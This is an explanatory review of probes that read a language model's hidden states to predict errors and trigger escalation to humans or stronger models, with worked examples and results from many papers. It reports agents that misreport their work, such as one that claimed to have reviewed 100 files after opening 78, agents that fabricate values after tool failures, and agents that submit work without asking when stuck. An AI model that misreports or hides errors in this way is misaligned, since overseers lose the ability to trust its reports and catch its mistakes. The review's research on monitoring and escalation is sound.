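# Probes of a language model's hidden states as a trigger for escalation

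## What is a correctness probe, and why not simply ask the agent?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and estimates how likely the model's answer or action is to be right. One proposed use is as an alarm for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file reader or a command line. When the probe's estimate is low, the surrounding system can escalate, which means handing the case to a human, a stronger model or a further check instead of letting the agent proceed. The alarm would be useless if agents reported all their errors, but they leave many unreported.

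In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear example of an unreported error. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to review 100 configuration files for a cloud system and write a one-page brief on its security. The agent wrote that it had read all of the files, but the log of its tool calls shows that it opened only 78. One of the 22 unopened files held the only planted defect, a fraud alarm with its response action switched off. The brief did not mention the defect, and the agent neither expressed doubt nor asked for help.

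In 67.9% of 1,140 runs with twelve models, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The tasks demanded unusually thorough reading, so these rates do not apply to agent work in general. A script that compares the final report with the log would have caught the false claim about the 100 files without a probe. Other errors cannot be caught this way. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to vet, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified the proof. The model had the whole file in its context, and nothing in the log looks wrong.

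### Hidden states and the training of a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. This vector is called a hidden state, or activation. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute probabilities for the next token. Each hidden state depends on all the text before it, so the one at the end of an answer can contain information about both the question and the answer.

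To train a probe, researchers run the model on many tasks, label the results right or wrong, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this with programming tasks. The labels come from unit tests, small programs that check what a piece of code does. The probe reads a single vector, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. From this it estimates P(IK), the probability that the model will answer correctly.

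Most probes are linear. A common choice is logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training picks w and b so that p comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The language model itself stays as it was. For each new case the output is one number between 0 and 1.

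A probe can also judge an existing answer. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with a correct answer and a wrong one, sampled from the model's own output where possible, and takes the hidden state at the answer's last token. It fits a separate logistic regression for every layer and keeps the layer that does best on questions set aside for that choice. The probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) is more elaborate. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it updates its estimate after each step of a chain of reasoning.

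The probe's training set has to include questions the model gets wrong. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the model has memorised the questions or can answer them all easily, the probe has no examples of uncertainty to learn from. This becomes harder to avoid as models improve, because they answer the questions in old test sets correctly.

### How to score a probe

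Suppose an agent finishes ten tasks, six correctly and four incorrectly. Each task's alarm score is 1 minus the probe's output. The four incorrect runs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The six correct runs score 0.8, 0.3, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores above a randomly chosen correct run. Four errors and six correct runs make 24 pairs, and the error scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The code probe reached 0.881 on tasks outside its training set. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so part of a probe's success may come from something trivial.

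An alarm also needs a threshold. If the system escalates every run that scores above 0.5, it flags three of the four errors and one of the six correct runs. Its recall, the share of errors it flags, is 75%, and its false alarm rate, the share of correct runs it flags, is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises recall to 100% and the false alarm rate to 50%.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among many cases with an alarm score near 0.3, about 30% should turn out to be errors. The ten scores above add up to 4.0, which matches the four errors, so the predictions are right on average. If every score were halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.79 because the order would not change, but the probe would predict two errors where there are four. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They group cases by predicted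 probability and average the gap between prediction and outcome, so 0 is perfect.

When errors are rare, many of the cases sent to a reviewer can be correct even if the false alarm rate is low. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, when the database showed they had not. There were 616 such runs and 8,146 real successes. A classifier that read only the text of each run, not the hidden states, caught 72% of the false claims when it flagged a tenth of all runs. Those figures imply that it flagged only about 5% of the real successes, yet these made up about half of the flagged runs.

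### Asking the agent

The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the agent how sure it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC of the estimates |
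|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is the lesser problem, since a developer can rescale the estimates, which brought the ECE down to 0.01 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But rescaling doesn't change how the estimates rank the solutions, and an AUROC this close to 0.5 means that the ranking hardly separates good solutions from bad ones. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised Claude's AUROC to 0.64, though with 100 tasks the uncertainty ranges from 0.51 to 0.76. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same overconfidence in other settings. The confidence of GPT-5.1 agents exceeded their success rate on all five benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

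An agent might still ask for help at the right moment even if its confidence estimates are poor. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with tasks that agents couldn't complete without asking questions. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information per task and gave the agent a tool that returned a missing piece whenever a question targeted it. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14.0% of the gaps by asking, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models, resolved 61.2%. On software tasks, no model resolved more than 36.2%. Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when given all the information at the start and 39.3% when it had to ask.

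In 45% of the Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, without asking a question. A monitor that reads the reasoning could have caught these cases without a probe.

Agents can get better at reporting problems, sometimes with little effort. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents whose tools broke in the middle of a task asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate by an order of magnitude. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and the gains transferred between database and software tasks in both directions. So agents can learn to escalate, but it is hard to rely on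 them to do so because their behaviour varies with the prompt, the model and the kind of task.

### Act or Escalate?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how much the decision to act or escalate varies between models. They split the decision into two parts: the model's estimate of its own accuracy, and the accuracy it requires before acting alone. Eight models from four families made yes-or-no predictions about recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers judged a comment toxic. Each case came with a hint giving a simple rule's accuracy on cases of that type, for example 91%. The model made its prediction and then, in a second turn, chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

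The hint supplied the accuracy, so the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each accuracy level. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. The threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. It was 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for GPT-5-mini. A company that swaps one model for another in the same family could therefore go from an agent that acts when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong to one that escalates most of its work. The thresholds are rough because the underlying curves are noisy, and for two models the fitted line put the threshold at an impossible value above 100%.

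Without the hint, a model's rate of escalation reflects its own belief about its accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred that belief from the curves and found that models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred belief averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but on individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

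The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour. They assumed that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%, and they counted how often each model made the better choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt also states the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
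| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that copy the accuracy from the hint, compute the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in nearly every case, including on a dataset not used in training. The hint made this easier, because it contains the one number that the calculation needs. Without the hint, the model made the right choice about 84% of the time overall, and between 48% and 68% of the time at the cost ratio of four. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

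Training had taught the model a sound rule but had not given it a reliable probability to use in that rule. A correctness probe might supply that probability, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not test one, and their tasks were simple predictions with fixed, known costs.

### Three meanings of independence

A probe is appealing because its signal is independent of the model's output. "Independent" can mean three different things here, and each needs its own evidence.

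A correctness probe computes its score from the model's hidden states, so the signal does not pass through the model's words. The agent does not have to notice a problem, admit it or decide to ask for help. A working implementation is enough to show this, but building one requires access to the model's internals. The text can still influence the score, because the hidden states depend on everything in the context, including what the model has already written. The score may therefore partly reflect the length of a prompt or the tone of an answer.

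A probe may also carry information that the agent's words lack. To show this, researchers have to compare it with output-side signals, which are those readable without hidden states: the text, stated confidence, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples. Beating stated confidence alone is not enough. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe did so in all 24 comparisons, with an expected calibration error 5 to 38 times lower. The margin was smaller in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which compared a linear probe with a wider set of output-side signals. After recalibration, the probe had a Brier score of 0.184 and the best output-side signal had 0.187. The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also accounts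 for question difficulty. With that included, hidden states from early in the reasoning add little across questions, though they still help to separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

There is reason to expect some overlap between a probe's score and the model's stated confidence, because the model computes its stated confidence from hidden states too. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces this computation in detail. Hidden states can also contain more information about the model's confidence than its output reveals, without containing more information about whether its answer is correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations accounted for both stated confidence and a separate calibrated measure better than either accounted for the other, but they predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.59,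 against 0.62 for the calibrated measure.

Finally, it can mean that the signal stays valid when training teaches the model to report less doubt. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, though they did not test this. Expressed doubt can change separately from the answers. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that adds hedges to a model's answers and is designed to leave their content unchanged. But in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence also changed its internal states, which could make a previously fitted probe less accurate. A direct test would be to train a model to sound more certain, keep the old probe fixed, and measure the probe's recall and false alarm rate on new errors.

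A probe that keeps working after such training could be worth having even if it adds nothing to stated confidence today, but the training could also cause a probe that now beats stated confidence by a wide margin to fail.

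## Can hidden states show, before a model answers, whether it will be right?

If a probe can predict failure from the question alone, the system can escalate a case without spending compute on a failed attempt, and before an agent has sent or deleted anything. But such a probe has less information than one that also uses the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested the idea in 2022, and later work has moved from retraining the model to probing it without retraining.

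### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that later papers still use. One of them, P(True), scores an answer the model has already given. The researchers sample an answer, ask the model whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to "True". This self-judgement doesn't require hidden states. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, at 52 billion parameters, gave reasonably calibrated probabilities. Without examples, it still separated right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

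P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes before any answer. Its target is the model's own success rate on the question. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the researchers sampled 30 answers with some randomness and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The training loss for that question is then

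−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 20/30, so the copies teach the model to predict a success rate of 67%. A success rate is not quite the same as knowledge. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about 75% of the time when someone asks it for a composite number between 1 and 100.

To produce the prediction, Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer that turns the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability. They trained the entire language model along with this layer, so the layer is not a correctness probe in the sense used here. Their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but the training may have created the information that the layer uses.

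The researchers trained one version on trivia only and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, filling in the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), and writing Python functions. They trained neither version on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
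|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The ranking of questions transferred in part, and very well from trivia to arithmetic, but the probabilities did not transfer. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia had a high AUROC but a Brier score more than four times that of the version whose training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly every passage, so its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 50% would score. It was underconfident on most new tasks, while the version with broader training was overconfident on GSM8K.

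Kadavath and colleagues document this failure but don't fully explain it. A likely reason is that training determines both which features go with success and what success rate each level of those features indicates, and that rate depends on the questions in the training set. On a new task with a different format and a different success rate, the scores can all be too low but still be in the right order.

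P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it on questions alone. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Hints for math problems also raised the estimate, though misleading hints raised it less than good ones. An agent's prompt usually contains documents and tool results, so a score that didn't reflect them would be of little use.

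### The difference-of-means probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, a paper they revised in March 2026, left the language model unchanged. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each question and averaged these vectors in two groups: questions that the model went on to answer correctly and questions that it got wrong. The probe is the line from one average to the other:

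w = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

To score a new question, they take its hidden state h, subtract the midpoint m between the two averages, and measure how far the result lies along w:

score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means that h lies on the "correct" side of the midpoint. Unlike logistic regression, this method has no weights to optimise, and its output is a distance and not a probability.

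Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers. Three questions that the model answered correctly gave (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), with an average of (4, 2). Three that it got wrong gave (0, −1), (1, −2) and (2, −3), with an average of (1, −2). Then w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question with the hidden state (3, 1) gets

(0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.1

and one with the hidden state (2, −2) gets −1.9. With a threshold at zero, the system would let the first question through and escalate the second.

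The same example shows how a probe's threshold can stop working even when its ranking doesn't change. Suppose the hidden states for questions on a new topic are all shifted by (−1, −2). Every score falls by 2.2, so the two questions now score −1.1 and −4.1. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but the system escalates both questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report similar cases. For Ministral 8B, a direction learned from trivia had an AUROC of 0.840 on questions about cities. With the trivia threshold as well, the classifier was 50.0% accurate, compared with 77.4% when both the direction and the threshold came from city questions.

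They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They first used 10,000 trivia questions to choose a layer for each model. Early layers did poorly, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. They then learned the direction from other trivia questions and tested it unchanged on five other question sets. Three cover the countries cities are in, the birth years of notable people, and the countries that won Olympic events. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

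The probe was compared with the model's stated confidence, given as a percentage, and with a classifier trained on the same record of right and wrong answers as the probe. The classifier's input is an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text, so it doesn't use the model's hidden states. The table averages the AUROCs over the six models.

| Test set | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
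|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same kind as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Excluding GSM8K, the probe beat stated confidence in 23 of the 24 combinations of a model and a new test set, by between 0.055 and 0.348. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence reached 0.913 and the probe 0.835. Part of the probe's margin comes from stated confidence being a weak baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed at about 0.50 on four of the six sets, which is no better than chance. A current frontier model may state its confidence more accurately, but nobody has run this comparison on one.

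The probe also beat the question-text classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons, losing only for Qwen on medals. But on trivia, where training and test questions came from the same source, the text classifier had the higher AUROC for five of the six models, and a more flexible version built from decision trees beat the probe for all six. The probe's advantage therefore appears when the topic changes. If an agent's future cases will look like its past ones, a classifier that reads only the request may do as well as one that reads hidden states.

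Training the probe on about 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction, and training it on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of 48,540. A developer could therefore build a probe from a modest log of cases marked right or wrong.

The direction learned from trivia failed on GSM8K, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601, and more trivia data did not help. Neither competitor did much better. This is mainly a failure of transfer, since the hidden states do contain some information about success on these problems, but along a different direction from the one for trivia. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction from GSM8K itself, a simple classifier based on it reached 65% to 67% accuracy.

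Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These replies counted as wrong in training, but they scored even lower than other wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction can also be read as a measure of confidence. If so, the probe will miss errors about which the model is confident. For example, one of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

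### Mathematics and code

A probe trained on mathematics predicts whether a model will answer mathematics problems correctly better than one trained on trivia does. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on mathematical and programming problems, using the hidden state at one of the last few tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained and tested on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.767. One trained on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, reached 0.720 on GSM8K. The researchers did not test transfer from mathematics to code.

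On programming problems, the probe reached 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A classifier that only counted the words in the problem, weighting rare ones more heavily, reached 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the word-count classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. In both cases, most of what the probe could predict could also be predicted from the problem's wording.

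Reasoning models are a harder test because much can happen between the question and the answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each setting to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. They found that the average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as reasoning increased, and concluded that more reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt. The results on the separate test sets are more mixed.

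| Test set | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition. With high reasoning the model solved 93.3% of the 30 problems, so the AUROC is based on only two failures and means very little, yet this set counts for a third of the average. On MATH, by far the largest of the three sets, the probe did not get worse. The evidence for a decline is better on GSM8K and on a fourth set, of 2,975 problems from another American competition, the AMC, where the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that replacing the linear probe with a small neural network recovers much of the loss, with an average of 0.76 at high reasoning. That gain comes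 entirely from the 30 AIME problems, since the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

### Sending problems to another model

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to decide which model should solve each problem. In the simplest version, a probe estimates a cheap model's chance of success, and the system escalates the problem to a stronger model if the estimate is below a threshold. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the cheap model, GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning as the strong one, and a threshold of 0.6, the pair matched the strong model's accuracy of about 91% on MATH at 17% lower cost.

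A second version chooses among five options, each with its own probe. For every problem it picks the option with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − λ × cost

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. On MATH this router reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56. The most expensive option, GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning, reached 92.0% for $40.00, so the router saved about 69%. The comparison flatters the router, because GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning reached 91.4% on its own for $11.78. Most of the saving was available by choosing a cheaper setting for every problem, without any probe. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone matched the router's 94.5% at slightly lower cost.

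A router with perfect knowledge of which option would succeed would have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44. The 3.6-point gap between that and 92.1% comes from errors in the probes' estimates, which in some cases failed to identify another model that would have succeeded.

### Acting only on confident predictions

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict what Llama 3.1 8B would do, rather than whether it would be right. The probes used the hidden state at the prompt's last token to predict, for example, which answer the model would pick after writing out its reasoning. If the probe was confident, the system returned the predicted answer and skipped the reasoning. Otherwise the model wrote out its reasoning as usual.

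They set the threshold with an approach from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled cases to control how often a predictor is wrong. They looked for the lowest confidence level above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were correct on cases it had not seen in training. For example, if the probe is right on 70 of the 80 cases with confidence above 0.7 (87.5%), then 0.7 is too low. If it is right on 46 of the 50 cases above 0.8 (92%), then 0.8 is acceptable. If no level reaches 90%, the probe makes no predictions.

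On 27 classification datasets, this cut the cost of running the model by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.34 percentage points at worst. The probes could also predict when the model would decline to answer. They were confident in 44% of cases on one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, about 15% on another, and 83% on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. When they were confident, they were right more than 90% of the time. The 90% target relies on new cases resembling those used to set the threshold, and on one task, predicting whether the model would follow a required output format, the probes' accuracy fell as low as 84%.

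The method failed at the task that matters most for escalation. Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, and got results close to random. They suggest that a linear probe cannot detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. The multiple-choice format may also have contributed. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some of the "correct" labels go to questions that it could not answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason. A conformal threshold cannot help if the scores carry no information about errors, because it can only select the cases where a probe is reliable.

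### Hard questions or self-knowledge?

Kadavath and colleagues raised the main objection to their own work, which is that a model that predicts its own success may only have learned which questions are hard in general. If so, there is little reason to read its hidden states, since another model could judge the difficulty from the text. Before training the probe, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* removes from each number in the hidden state whatever a linear relation with prompt length can explain. This addresses only one simple case of the objection, because a short problem can still be hard.

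Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, they looked at trivia questions that only one of the models could answer.

| | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only A answers correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Questions only B answers correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

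Each model gave higher P(IK) estimates to the questions that it could answer itself, though the difference was only about six percentage points. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have rated each group of questions in much the same way. In a second experiment, both models were trained to predict A's successes and B's. Model B was better than model A at predicting B's successes, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models were equally good at predicting A's successes, with an AUROC of 0.863.

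Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the problems people find hard with the ones the model gets wrong. The AMC problems come with difficulty scores based on school students' results. Probes of the hidden states predicted these scores with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 means a perfect match in order. They were less accurate at predicting how often the model itself would succeed, with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. As the model reasoned more, its success rate matched the human scores less closely, and at every level of reasoning the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the probe just measures what people find hard. It doesn't show that the information is private to the model, because an outside observer with a record of the model's past results could also learn its particular weaknesses.

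Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that one model can predict whether another will answer correctly about as well as that model can predict itself. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same record of Llama's results, was right 78.2% of the time. They then trained a single small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, and it predicted each one's successes better than a predictor trained for that model alone. Accuracy depended on access to the record, and a model had no advantage in predicting itself. Because this test used fine-tuned models rather than probes, it leaves open whether the original hidden states contain something that other models cannot learn.

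In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test whether a model's own hidden states predict its success better than other models' hidden states do. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. To predict each model's success, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the hidden states of the other two models as they read the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's hidden states were often the best outside source for predicting the other models' success.

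Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage of using a model's own hidden states. On about 80% of factual questions, two models were either both right or both wrong, so a probe that detects whether Gemma knows the answer will usually predict Llama's success too. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own hidden states then predicted its success better than another model's did in all nine combinations, by about 5%. In mathematics there was still no advantage. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which would fit the idea that the model looks up a fact and its hidden states reflect whether it found one.

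This is the clearest evidence that hidden states contain some self-knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of how useful that knowledge is. The selected questions are the worst case for an outside probe, because if it relies on signs that Gemma knows the answer, it will be wrong where Gemma and Llama differ. These questions are also a minority, and all the probes did worse on them than on the full set. On a realistic mix of questions, an outside model would have done about as well.

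Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results on new topics don't settle this. The probe clearly beat a classifier given only the question text, but that classifier used a general-purpose embedding, and another language model's hidden states might have transferred just as well. Neither paper tested another model's hidden states on new topics. That experiment would be valuable for escalation because many companies use models whose hidden states they cannot read. If an open model's hidden states predict those models' failures on unfamiliar topics, the companies could use them to decide when to escalate.

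Difficulty is a useful signal for escalation even without self-knowledge, since errors are more common on hard cases. But a score based on the question alone can't distinguish a successful attempt at that question from a failed one. If a model succeeds on a question two times out of three, the best possible P(IK) is 0.67 for successful and failed attempts alike. Using the early reasoning as well helps only if it shows whether the attempt is likely to succeed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probes used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning in 412 cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. They predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A language model fine-tuned to read the same opening text also did about as well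 as the probes across questions.

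## Can hidden states reveal an error in an answer already written?

Once a model has written an answer, a probe can, in principle, score a failed attempt below a successful attempt at the same question. But the developer has to choose which tokens and layers to probe, because only some may contain information about an error. A long answer contains many claims, so someone has to label each one, and the system has to combine many scores into one decision.

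### Which token to read

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the hidden states a model computes while reading them. Most of the statements came from the researchers rather than the model, so the study did not establish how well such a classifier would detect the model's own errors.

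Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used a different label. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question disagree in meaning. To compute it, researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

−Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03. The probe predicts this number from hidden states, so it avoids repeated sampling when the system is running, and its training needs no answer key. It detects errors somewhat less well than the sampling it replaces. It also has the same weakness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of 0.

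Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. They let four small models answer freely and trained linear probes at different positions in the text. The signal was strongest at the "exact answer tokens", those that would make the answer right or wrong if they changed. In a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, these are the tokens of the word "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC for two of the models. In WinoBias, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences that test for gender stereotypes.

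| Model and test set | End of the question | Last token of the answer | Exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

For Mistral on trivia, a probe at the end of the finished answer did worse than one that read only the question. Probing the answer helped there only when the probe read the right part of it. The best layers for both kinds of probe were usually in the middle of the model or later.

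Some of the improvement comes from focusing on the exact answer tokens, which also helps output-side signals. On math, the lowest token score in Llama's whole answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, and the lowest within the exact answer gave 0.89. Orgad and colleagues prompted a language model to extract these tokens, an extra step that a running system would have to repeat for every answer.

### Errors inside a long answer

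A long answer may contain dozens of such tokens, some right and some wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. The probes were meant to detect wrong or invented entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. An entity occupies specific tokens, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

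To collect errors, the researchers drew prompts from a pool of about 24,000 on specialised topics, well-known people, court cases and research literature, and told the models to give as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two labels as errors, so an obscure but correct citation can be counted as an error, and the probe may learn to flag obscurity as well as falsehood.

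Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. A person who looked up 50 entities agreed with the label in 84% of cases. The researchers also inserted 904 false details into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Their labelling method caught 80.6% of these but also marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as errors. The same method produced the labels for the long test answers, so the probes' scores on those answers measure agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong.

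Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in the last two digits. The training loss therefore has a token part and an entity part:

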